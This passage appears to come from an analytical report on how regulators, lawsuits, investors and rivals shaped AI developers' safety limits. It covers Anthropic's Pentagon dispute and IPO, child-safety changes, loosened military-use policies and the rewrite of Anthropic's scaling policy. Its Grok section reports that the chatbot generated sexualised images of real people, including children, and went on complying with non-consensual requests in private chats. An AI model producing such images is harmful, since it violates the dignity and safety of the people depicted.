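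The companies took the second view in public. The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published with OpenAI on 5 December did not announce a pause, and it cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. The companies did accept other limits, restricting access to the findings, withholding their methods and tightening security around their strongest models. They were also adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

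As VandeHei acknowledges, it is unclear whether any lab paused in private. Anthropic still published some work on cryptography. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical, according to the same paper. Anthropic might have done that research before any request, or the request might not have covered it.

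The agency later disputed the whole description. "The NSA is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports," it told Axios on 8 December, adding that it was working with the labs to defend against foreign spies (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency did not quite deny that the administration had asked for a pause in one line of research. It is also hard to tell how much the request changed, because the companies might have adopted most of these limits without being asked. Any responsible lab would guard such findings, and cryptographers commonly hold back details until users can protect themselves.

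### Grok's image generation

In xAI's case, the harm was already public. The company's usage policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children, but Grok's image tools did not reliably enforce it. In late December 2025, large numbers of users on X, the social network with the same owner, began asking Grok to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Some of the photographs showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

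On 9 January 2026 xAI restricted Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers, but did not change what subscribers could make. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, and California's attorney general opened another on 14 January. The same day, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, and that X would stop users from generating such images where they are illegal.

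The sequence is good evidence that regulators caused the second, broader change. Public disgust was already intense when xAI made the first, weaker change, and official action was the main new development in the five days between the two.

Grok followed the new rule more consistently on its public X account than in private chats. In tests that Reuters published in early February, reporters asked the chatbot to sexualise photographs of themselves and colleagues, often warning it that the person had not consented. It complied with 45 of the first 55 prompts. The public account had largely stopped producing such images by then. Regulators and journalists can easily watch a public account, but they have to test a private chatbot to find out what it does, so a company under pressure has more reason to fix the public account.

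### Protecting minors

Lawsuits from families and warnings from state attorneys general led several developers to change what teenagers can do with their chatbots. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to the leading AI companies, warning that companies would be held accountable if they knowingly harmed children.

| Developer | Rule before | Pressure | Rule after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Users aged 13 and over could chat freely with AI characters | Lawsuits from October 2024, the first by the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself; questions from regulators | No open-ended chat for under-18s from 25 November 2025 |
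| OpenAI | Teenagers could use ChatGPT without parental controls | A lawsuit in August 2025 by the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself; a letter from the attorneys general of California and Delaware | Parental controls from September 2025; software that estimates users' ages from January 2026 |
| Meta | Internal guidelines allowed "romantic or sensual" chats with children | A Reuters exposé in August 2025; a Senate inquiry; the attorneys general's letter | Meta deleted the passage, then suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in early 2026 |

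The attorneys general did not cause all of these changes. Meta deleted the passage after Reuters asked about it, before the attorneys general wrote. OpenAI announced its plan for parental controls on the day the parents sued, more than a week before the letter from California and Delaware. The attorneys general of those two states did have unusual leverage, because OpenAI needed their agreement to restructure. Character.AI made the most drastic change and cited regulators' questions among its reasons. But it was also defending several lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, and a jury verdict could have cost it more than action by a regulator.

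OpenAI soon began to treat adults and teenagers differently. In October 2025 Altman said that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, and that it would relax these restrictions for adults but keep the protections for teenagers. Those protections, which officials and grieving parents had demanded most insistently, lasted longer than the general restrictions.

### Whether a limit outlasts the threat

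A developer that adopted a limit only to avoid a penalty has little reason to keep it once the penalty becomes unlikely. It may still keep the limit if removing it would attract attention, or if its rivals have the same limit and keeping it loses no customers. The surest way to preserve a limit is to put it into law. California did this for part of the child-safety changes. Since January 2026, it has required companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s goes further than that law requires, so the company could reverse it.

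Anthropic kept its new classifier and commitments after Commerce withdrew the export controls, but this doesn't show that they would last without government pressure, because the threat never really ended. Kessler renewed it in July, and every later model had to pass through the same informal process. OpenAI's behaviour is just as hard to interpret. In June it said that the government's process should not become the default. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI at first limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its new Astra model to trusted testers. This time it announced that the model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI may have decided that staged release is sensible for dangerous models, or it may have preferred to impose the limit itself before officials asked.

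Some limits ought to lapse. Anthropic said in June that it would keep refining Fable's classifier to block fewer legitimate requests, which would in one sense loosen the limit but would also improve it. Secrecy about the cryptographic weaknesses will also matter less once organisations have moved to encryption without them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

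## Investors, customers and valuation

The Pentagon agreement that Anthropic stood to lose in February 2026 was worth up to $200 million, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) cited an estimate that $200 million was about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. Because the agreement ran for two years, the yearly share was closer to 0.5%. Anthropic could easily have absorbed that loss, but its executives and backers worried that the Pentagon's threat might also drive away customers, suppliers and lenders.

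### How a threat to one contract spreads

Suppose a manufacturer earns $500 million a year from Pentagon work and saves $2 million a year by using Claude instead of a rival's model. It does better to drop Claude if it sees more than a 0.4% chance of losing the Pentagon work by keeping it. Its lawyers may think the threat has no legal basis and still recommend switching. A company that only hopes to sell to the government faces the same choice with less at stake.

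Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, described this fear in a sworn declaration that The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* quotes at length. On the weekend after Hegseth's post, a major investor told Rao that the department had contacted several of the investor's portfolio companies about their use of Claude. Law firms sent alerts suggesting that defense contractors reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. Some news outlets treated Hegseth's broad ban as already in force.

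Losing suppliers would have hurt Anthropic faster than losing customers. It depends on companies such as Amazon, Google and Nvidia for chips and cloud services, and those companies also sell to the military. They kept supplying Anthropic despite Hegseth's threat. By mid-2026 Anthropic had promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years and up to $45 billion with SpaceX by May 2029, according to InterCapital, an investment firm. SpaceX owns xAI, so even the parent company of a direct rival was willing to do business with Anthropic.

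Anthropic also needed outside capital. Rao said the company had earned a little over $5 billion since it began selling its models, had spent over $10 billion on training and running them, and had raised more than $60 billion from investors. Axios reported that over 200 venture investors had provided the money, half of it in the previous month. Anthropic had also bought computing equipment through long-term financing, which requires lenders to believe it can still pay years later.

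Rao feared that these effects would reinforce one another. Investors avoid companies that are losing customers, and customers avoid suppliers that look short of money. A developer that cannot raise capital cannot train its next model, which gives both groups another reason to leave. As in a bank run, investors and customers may have reason to leave only because they expect others to. A few large partners can stop this by staying, so Microsoft's decision to keep working with Anthropic outside defense probably helped.

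### What Anthropic's backers did in March

Investors responded quickly to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, mostly in private. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* reported on 4 March that Amodei had discussed it with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, and other major investors and partners. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq had contacted Anthropic's executives and were talking to other investors about possible solutions. Some investors were approaching people they knew in the Trump administration. Their main aim was to prevent a ban on Anthropic's products at every Pentagon contractor.

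The same day, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Nvidia, Apple and OpenAI, wrote a letter expressing concern that the department was considering a supply-chain-risk designation "in response to a procurement dispute". The letter did not name Anthropic. Every member had an interest in the principle the letter defended, and Amazon and Nvidia could object through the association rather than under their own names.

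Jassy was more cautious in person, and declined to take Anthropic's side when the company came up in a meeting with Hegseth, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*. Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic, which was also the biggest user of Amazon's AI chips. But Amazon also sells cloud services to the military, and an investor with government business can lose money by defending a company it has invested in.

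However, the investors' silence does not prove that they were indifferent. One told Albergotti that speaking up might inflame the administration, and another said that Anthropic had asked them to say nothing.

Investors disagreed about the refusal itself. Mathews interviewed six people who had invested in Anthropic, out of roughly 270 investors:

- Jacques Tohme of Amerocap "did not agree" with the company's position.
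- J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected its views on surveillance and weapons but disliked seeing a national security matter argued in public. He also pointed out that America's adversaries were pursuing those capabilities with far fewer constraints. He expected little financial harm, since it was "really just one contract".
- Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital publicly supported Amodei.
- Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected a "net positive" for the business, and thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it turned out otherwise.

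Six people are too few to represent 270, and the largest shareholders' opinions matter most. But the interviews show that not all investors wanted a settlement regardless of its terms.

### Calming the dispute or dropping the limits

Investors can ask a chief executive to be more diplomatic without asking him to change any policy. Most of the pressure reported in March was of this kind. Some investors told Reuters they were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised Pentagon officials instead of cultivating them, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". Some also thought that if he was seen to capitulate, he would alienate employees and the consumers who had come to Claude because of his stance. These investors were considering both the loss from refusing and the loss from conceding, which is R in the earlier model.

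Amodei's next actions fit that advice. He publicly apologised for the tone of a leaked internal memo, in which he had called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and suggested that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. He said the memo did not reflect his considered views. Anthropic sued the government on the next working day, so he had softened his language without giving up either limit. However, the embarrassment of the leak could explain the apology without any push from investors.

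When the other side refuses to compromise, investors who press for a deal are in effect pressing for a concession, perhaps without intending to. Investors told Anthropic that they supported it and wanted it to find a solution with the Pentagon. But the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, so a solution might have required Anthropic to give something up. No one has reported that a major backer told Amodei to accept the Pentagon's terms, although such a conversation would probably have stayed private.

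### The losses Anthropic predicted

When Anthropic sued on 9 March, it had to show the court that the penalties were causing serious harm. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists the figures three executives gave under oath.

| Business affected | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | Immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue |
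| All work carried out for the Pentagon | Hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk |
| Public sector as a whole | More than $500 million in expected annual recurring revenue could shrink substantially or disappear |
| Defense contractors and others dependent on the Pentagon | 50% to 100% of revenue from them |
| The whole company | 2026 revenue lower by "multiple billions of dollars" |

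The range is wide because Rao's team was estimating how customers would interpret the penalties. Anthropic would lose hundreds of millions of dollars if customers thought the penalties covered only work for the Pentagon, but billions if many of them thought any dealings with Anthropic could endanger their government contracts.

The executives also said that a partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had replaced Claude with a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration project, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected sales. They said the dispute had disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions. Another customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company cut its planned contract from $10 million to $5 million. More than 100 business customers wrote or called to ask what the designation meant for them.

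Those deals add up to about $300 million at most, and some of that was only delayed, so the estimate of multiple billions is mainly a forecast of what other customers would do. The executives were under oath, which discouraged them from inventing figures. But they were also trying to persuade a judge to block the penalties, which gave them a strong reason to stress the worst plausible outcome. The Northern District of California noted that the government did not rebut the estimates. They are good evidence that some customers reacted within days, but weaker evidence of how much Anthropic would have lost over a year.

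The Food and Drug Administration project is especially informative because it had nothing to do with defense, and the designation could not lawfully cover it. The president's order to every federal agency could have affected the project until the court blocked the order, but the partner acted before learning whether it would.

### What happened to sales

Anthropic's sales grew rapidly in the months that followed. Its run rate, which is recent revenue projected over a full year, rose from $14 billion to about $19 billion in the few weeks to early March. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* put it at $47 billion in May. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion in the nine months to 30 September, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025.

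Some of the early gains clearly came from the dispute. In the days after OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, Claude became the most downloaded app in both the Apple and Android stores, and Anthropic said it gained a record number of new users on Monday 2 March. But business customers provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and people who download a free app may never pay. The rise from $14 billion to $19 billion is also weak evidence of the refusal's effect, because much of it probably came before the penalties.

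Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives revenue of $16.8 billion for July to September, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Together with the nine-month total, that implies revenue of about $4.8 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, when it more than doubled. The reasons he gives for the slowdown are not political. He attributes it mainly to the products, saying that several of Anthropic's models were unpopular, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and customers were concerned about how Fable retained their data. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI over the summer.

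### The political risks in the S-1

Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks, and the political ones are unusually specific. Anthropic wrote that its positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures", but did not name the president or his administration. It also listed its open disputes with the US government, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The table compares the main risks with what had already happened.

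| Risk | What Anthropic says might happen | Position on 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Selective enforcement | Officials act against Anthropic but not against rivals in a similar position | One court had found unlawful retaliation; another had rejected that claim |
| Government contracts | Agencies treat it less favourably than other suppliers | The Pentagon had excluded it |
| Visas | Its staff fare worse in immigration decisions | The filing identified no completed action |
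| Investigations | Agencies open inquiries because of its views | The Federal Trade Commission had an inquiry under way, for reasons that may have nothing to do with politics |
| Export controls | The Commerce Department restores restrictions on its models | Commerce had imposed them in June and lifted them after 18 days |
| Antitrust | Regulators examine its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom | A possibility |

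The risk to visas is the least familiar. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) notes that the filing does not give the number of employees who could be affected. AI developers recruit researchers worldwide, so an administration could hurt a company by delaying their visas, without cancelling any contract. The company would also find it hard to prove that the delay was meant as punishment.

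Anthropic warned that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Court victories therefore reduce this harm but don't remove it. In June, eleven days after Anthropic confidentially filed for its IPO, export controls had raised a related worry that the government could shut the company down (Roytburg 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*).

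### How much a risk factor can prove

Companies write risk factors defensively. Under US securities law, buyers of shares can sue if a registration statement leaves out something important, and they will look for an omission if the price falls. Warning about something that never happens does the company very little harm, so lawyers include almost anything that might matter. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies, particularly government contractors, routinely warn about changes in policy.

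A risk factor is therefore poor evidence that an event is likely. It gives no probability, so it can't supply q in the earlier model. Its statements about past events are much more reliable, because investors and regulators can check them. A risk factor also shows that the company and its lawyers considered the risk specific enough to describe. For example, Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that it could be "disproportionately or selectively targeted" because of its positions on AI safety, which is more specific than a standard warning about changing regulations.

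The company also has an incentive to reassure buyers. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible and understated how much it would give up for safety. A filing that has to satisfy lawyers and attract investors may exaggerate some dangers and play down others.

Comparing Anthropic's wording with the prospectus for SpaceX's offering in June would help show which warnings are standard. If a company that accepted the Pentagon's terms also warned of selective punishment for its opinions, Anthropic's wording would be less significant. If OpenAI goes public, its filing will allow a closer comparison, because OpenAI signed the Pentagon's contract but says it has similar red lines to Anthropic's.

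Anthropic told investors that it had supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and that it expected to continue. Admitting this risked putting off investors worried about political trouble, which makes it more believable than a promise of good behaviour would have been. However, the statement concerns advocacy and does not commit Anthropic to keeping any particular safety limit, since a company can go on campaigning for regulation while it loosens its own usage policy.

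### From $380 billion to $1.5 trillion

In late May Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). That put it ahead of OpenAI, which had said in March that it was worth $852 billion. On 18 November Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion (Anthropic, 2026). It had first proposed $70 to $78 a share, and it increased the offering from 825 million shares to 980 million.

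Most of this increase reflects higher revenue. The table shows each valuation divided by annualised revenue. The November figure uses third-quarter revenue multiplied by four, which probably understates Anthropic's annualised revenue by then.

| 2026 | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
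| November | $1.5 trillion | $67 billion | 22 |

Investors were paying less for each dollar of revenue in May than in February. At February's ratio, the company would have been worth almost $1.3 trillion in May, about $310 billion more than its actual valuation. Investors usually pay a lower multiple as a company gets bigger and its fastest growth nears an end, so political risk from the dispute might account for some of the difference or none of it.

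Rao's fear about capital did not come true. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's total fundraising at $141 billion by late October, up from a little over $60 billion when Rao wrote his declaration. The public offering brought in another $79 billion. Seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, also agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares, although the D.C. Circuit had upheld one of the Pentagon's designations two months earlier. Google and Nvidia both supply the military, so they evidently did not expect the Pentagon to punish them for owning part of Anthropic.

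Anthropic will still need investors' and lenders' confidence. If it had $131 billion in hand, as Mowshowitz calculates, the November proceeds would bring the total to about $236 billion. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Revenue will have to pay for much of the rest, so if a penalty frightened customers, those commitments could quickly become hard to meet.

The share price has swung widely since trading began. The values in the last column scale the $1.5 trillion valuation by the price.

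| Date | Share price | Approximate value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.8 trillion |
| Low in the week of 23 November | $73.85 | $1.3 trillion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $1.9 trillion |
| 3 December | $119.68 | $2.2 trillion |

American share indexes fell to seven-month lows on the first day of trading, Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Anthropic's shares dropped below the offer price within days and then recovered. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) connects the rebound with debate about the company's growth, its spending and proposals to slow some AI development. The shares reached an intraday record of $123.18 on 3 December, according to EconoTimes'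 *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

Public shareholders may add new pressure. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* expects that if OpenAI releases a stronger model first, analysts will call Anthropic slow and too safe, even if it was right to wait. A daily share price also gives officials a quicker way to hurt the company. In February, an angry post from a cabinet secretary led to worried inquiries from customers and investors. A similar post could now wipe billions off the value of employees' shares within minutes.

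### Did refusing cost Anthropic anything?

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and its valuation roughly quadrupled in nine months. The rise may not show that investors were unconcerned about the refusal. When the government cited it in court as a reason not to grant an injunction, Judge Lin replied that the valuation had risen while her earlier order was holding back the penalties.

Her answer limits what anyone can learn from the figures. The full set of penalties was in force for only 27 days, from 27 February to 26 March. For most of the year, investors valued a company that had lost its Pentagon work but could still sell to other agencies and to contractors' unrelated businesses. They were pricing the outcome Hegseth had threatened only as something that might return on appeal.

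Growth on this scale can also hide a large loss. Suppose the dispute cost Anthropic $3 billion in sales by the end of September, which would fit Rao's "multiple billions". Without it, nine-month revenue would have been $36.2 billion instead of $33.2 billion, and would have grown by a factor of 14.5 instead of 13.3. Nobody could detect the loss from the total alone. Losing every public-sector customer would have been even harder to notice, because the $500 million Anthropic expected from them is less than 1% of its annualised third-quarter revenue.

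The wider market also makes it harder to tell how political risk affected Anthropic's valuation. Investors were eager to buy almost anything connected with AI in the spring, when WNYC's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* described soaring prices for chip companies. That rising market would have lifted Anthropic's valuation in May with or without a dispute. By November AI shares were falling, yet Anthropic still sold its own above the proposed price range. This is evidence of strong demand for the company, but it does not show whether investors ignored the political risk or noticed it and demanded a lower price.

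Private valuations tend to understate political risk. A funding round records the price that willing buyers paid, and an investor who thinks the government might destroy the company stays out. If enough money comes from people who aren't worried, the price may barely reflect the fears of everyone else.

Measuring the refusal's effect on shareholders requires comparing Anthropic's value with what it would have been without the dispute, which no one can observe. If it would have been $1.6 trillion in November, the refusal cost shareholders $100 billion, even though they had made a fortune. But if admiration for the company brought in customers and engineers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, its value without the dispute might have been $1.4 trillion, in which case the refusal gained shareholders $100 billion.

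Anthropic kept its suppliers, raised record sums and sold far more than before, which rules out the worst predictions, including the spiral that Rao described. The refusal may still have lowered the company's value by several per cent, had no effect, or raised it. The result may not hold for other developers. A company that grew more slowly, or relied on the government for a third of its sales, could suffer the same penalties and fail before a judge blocked them.

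### What an event study would need

Economists often measure the effect of news on a company with an event study. They estimate how its shares normally move with the market, and then check whether they moved differently when the news came out:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a is the share's usual daily drift, and b measures how strongly the share price responds to the market. On 30 November Anthropic's shares rose 15.86% and the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). If a is zero and b is 1.5, an invented but plausible figure, the market accounts for about 2.2 percentage points of the rise, and the abnormal return is about 13.7%.

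Most of the data this method requires does not exist for Anthropic. Researchers usually estimate a and b from a hundred or more trading days before the event. Anthropic's shares were not yet trading when Hegseth announced the designation, when Lin blocked it, when Commerce imposed export controls or when the D.C. Circuit ruled. By 3 December they had traded for ten sessions. Mowshowitz mentions prediction markets that tracked the company's valuation before the offering and fell about 4% on its third-quarter results. These could be a rough substitute for share prices in studying the September ruling, although such markets can be small and easily moved by a few traders.

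The shares are also so volatile that only a very large effect would show. If they typically move by 8% a day for reasons unrelated to politics, a researcher would need to see a one-day change of about 16% to confidently distinguish it from noise. At a value of $2.2 trillion, that is about $350 billion, nearly the company's entire value in February.

The news must also be a surprise for the price change to reflect the full cost. Suppose investors see a 30% chance that a court will restore the broad penalties, and expect those penalties to reduce Anthropic's value by 10%. The price already includes a 3% discount. If the court restores the penalties, the shares fall by about 7%, and if it refuses, they rise by about 3%. A researcher who took the 7% fall as the full cost would underestimate it, and would need to know what investors had expected to correct the figure. The D.C. Circuit's decision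 on whether to rehear Anthropic's case will pose this problem, because lawyers have been publicly predicting the outcome.

Anthropic's sales records would allow a better test than its share price. A researcher could match customers that have Pentagon contracts with similar customers that have none, then compare how much each group spent on Claude before and after 27 February. General growth in demand and the popularity of each new model would affect both groups, so a gap that opened between them in March would be good evidence of a political cost. Any narrowing of the gap after Lin's order would show how much of that cost the court had removed.

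## How usage policies and safety frameworks have changed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each loosened or waived a rule on military or intelligence work between January 2024 and February 2025. Each change came at least eleven months before the Pentagon made "any lawful use" terms a general requirement. No official is known to have threatened any of the companies over the rule it changed.

### Rules on military and intelligence work

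| Change | Earlier rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | No developing or using weapons; the military no longer appears |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | One usage policy for all customers | Selected government agencies may use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence |
| Meta, November 2024 | No use of its Llama models for military purposes, warfare or espionage | The same text, but US national security agencies and their contractors are exempt |
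| Google, February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No list of banned applications; a promise of "appropriate human oversight" and respect for human rights |

OpenAI was the least transparent about its change. The new wording allowed a navy to use ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising maintenance records, which the old wording had banned, but still not for designing a torpedo. The vague changelog entry did not mention that OpenAI had deleted the word "military", and the public learned of it two days later from The Intercept. OpenAI told the publication that it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. It also said that some national security work fitted its mission, and that it was already helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with tools to secure open-source software. The second reason explains more, since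 a short list of principles could easily have kept the word "military". The current rule, which requires OpenAI's approval for national security work, is stricter on paper than the January 2024 text but leaves each decision to the company.

When Anthropic announced its exceptions, it gave examples such as detecting human trafficking or foreign influence campaigns, and said its restrictions on weapons and malicious cyber operations would stay. The exceptions later grew to cover offensive cyber operations with Claude Gov. Anthropic may never have counted lawful military hacking as malicious, but anyone relying on its public page on exceptions would underestimate what it has permitted.

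Meta kept its published ban on military use but announced an exemption on 4 November 2024, naming Lockheed Martin and Palantir among the contractors that would use Llama. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, argued that America would be safer and richer if the world built on American open models rather than Chinese ones. Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older Llama model for military use. The report may have hurried the announcement, but Meta is unlikely to have lined up more than a dozen partners in three days. The policy Meta published with Llama 4 in April 2025 still included the ban. Anyone can download Llama and run it privately, so Meta had little chance of enforcing the ban against a foreign army. In practice, the ban mainly kept out law-abiding American agencies, which makes the exemption easier to defend.

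Google pledged in 2018 not to pursue certain applications of AI, after its staff revolted over a Pentagon contract. When it replaced the pledge on 4 February 2025, two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, published a post about global competition for AI leadership. They wrote that democracies should lead and that companies should help support national security. The post linked to the new principles but did not mention that Google had removed the list of banned applications, and reporters pointed that out the same day.

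The first three changes came before Trump took office, so his administration did not cause them. OpenAI and Anthropic acted under President Biden, and Meta made its announcement the day before the 2024 election. Google acted two weeks after Trump took office, so the new political climate may have influenced it. But by then three competitors had opened their models to defense or intelligence customers, and Google had an obvious commercial reason to follow. Political risk probably mattered less in this period than political opportunity, because governments had begun to buy AI and the old rules hindered sales.

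Developers also loosen rules that no government has asked them to loosen. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that it would replace its ban on all lobbying and campaign content with a narrower ban on deception, disruption of democratic processes and the targeting of voters. The change took effect a month later.

### OpenAI's clause on rival releases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release when a model crosses a threshold in one of three areas, including biological and chemical weapons.

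In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception allowing it to adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer.

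The idea behind this is reasonable. If anyone can already get a rival's model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, OpenAI protects few people by refusing the same request, and its safeguards still inconvenience honest biologists. But the same reasoning makes the promise about overall risk easy to keep, because once one dangerous model is available, a second adds little risk and a third even less. If safeguards were scored out of ten, and a rival released a comparable model with a score of three, OpenAI could drop from eight to four and still be more protective than the rival. The most careless developer would then largely determine how careful the others had to be, and OpenAI alone would judge whether it had met its conditions. The most useful condition is the duty to acknowledge an adjustment, because it at least lets outsiders object.

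Critics singled out this clause when the framework appeared (Fortune, 2025), and they also objected that OpenAI had made testing for a model's ability to spread disinformation voluntary. There is no sign that a government asked for either change. In the post announcing the clause, OpenAI explained it as a response to other developers, some of which had already written something similar. Anthropic had broadened its version in October 2024, and Google's February 2025 framework made the company's adoption of the safeguards depend partly on whether others adopted them. Three competitors reserved much the same freedom within about six months, which suggests that they were worried about one another.

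### What Anthropic had promised about pausing

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, for each level of capability. Anthropic described the second and third safety levels in detail and left the fourth and fifth largely undefined, intending to fill them in once it knew more about stronger models.

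In 2024, Anthropic summarised the policy as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". This condition gave the policy its force, because a developer that keeps such a promise has to stop when its safety work falls behind, whatever its competitors are doing.

Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which widened over time, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the policy's second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. This broader exception was in a footnote, and many readers believed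 Anthropic had bound itself unconditionally.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise with the arrangements in the right-hand column.

| | Before | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | Pause training or release, unless the exception applied | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Defences against chemical and biological misuse | The third safety level | The same level, whatever competitors do |
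| Protecting models from theft by states | Required for more capable future models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Plans for future safeguards | Requirements for the next levels | A public roadmap of non-binding goals |
| Account of the danger | Reports on whether safeguards met the standard | A report every three to six months on the overall risk, including from some models used only internally |

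Anthropic will delay in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a "highly capable" model, one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse. Neither covers the case Anthropic expects, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic may then go ahead, but if it relies on the argument that rivals pose the same danger anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

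### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic's central claim is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It wrote that if it stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that he did not think it made sense to make one-sided commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted by Duffy and Eadicicco in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*).

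Anthropic also gave three reasons why the old policy had stopped working. First, its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Second, it had hoped that crossing one would persuade governments and competitors to act, but it faced "an anti-regulatory political climate". Third, one company may be unable to implement the highest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND has concluded that nobody can yet protect a model from the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

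Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a franker account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to be ready without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He thought this was already distorting the company's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have been "extremely damaging to the company", so there was enormous pressure to find that it had not. He had felt that pressure himself, but did not think it had led Anthropic to make an unreasonable decision.

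An invented example shows what the claim about competitors needs in order to work. Suppose a careful developer's models carry a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless developer's carry 5%. If the two risks are independent, the total is

1 − (0.99 × 0.95) = 5.95%

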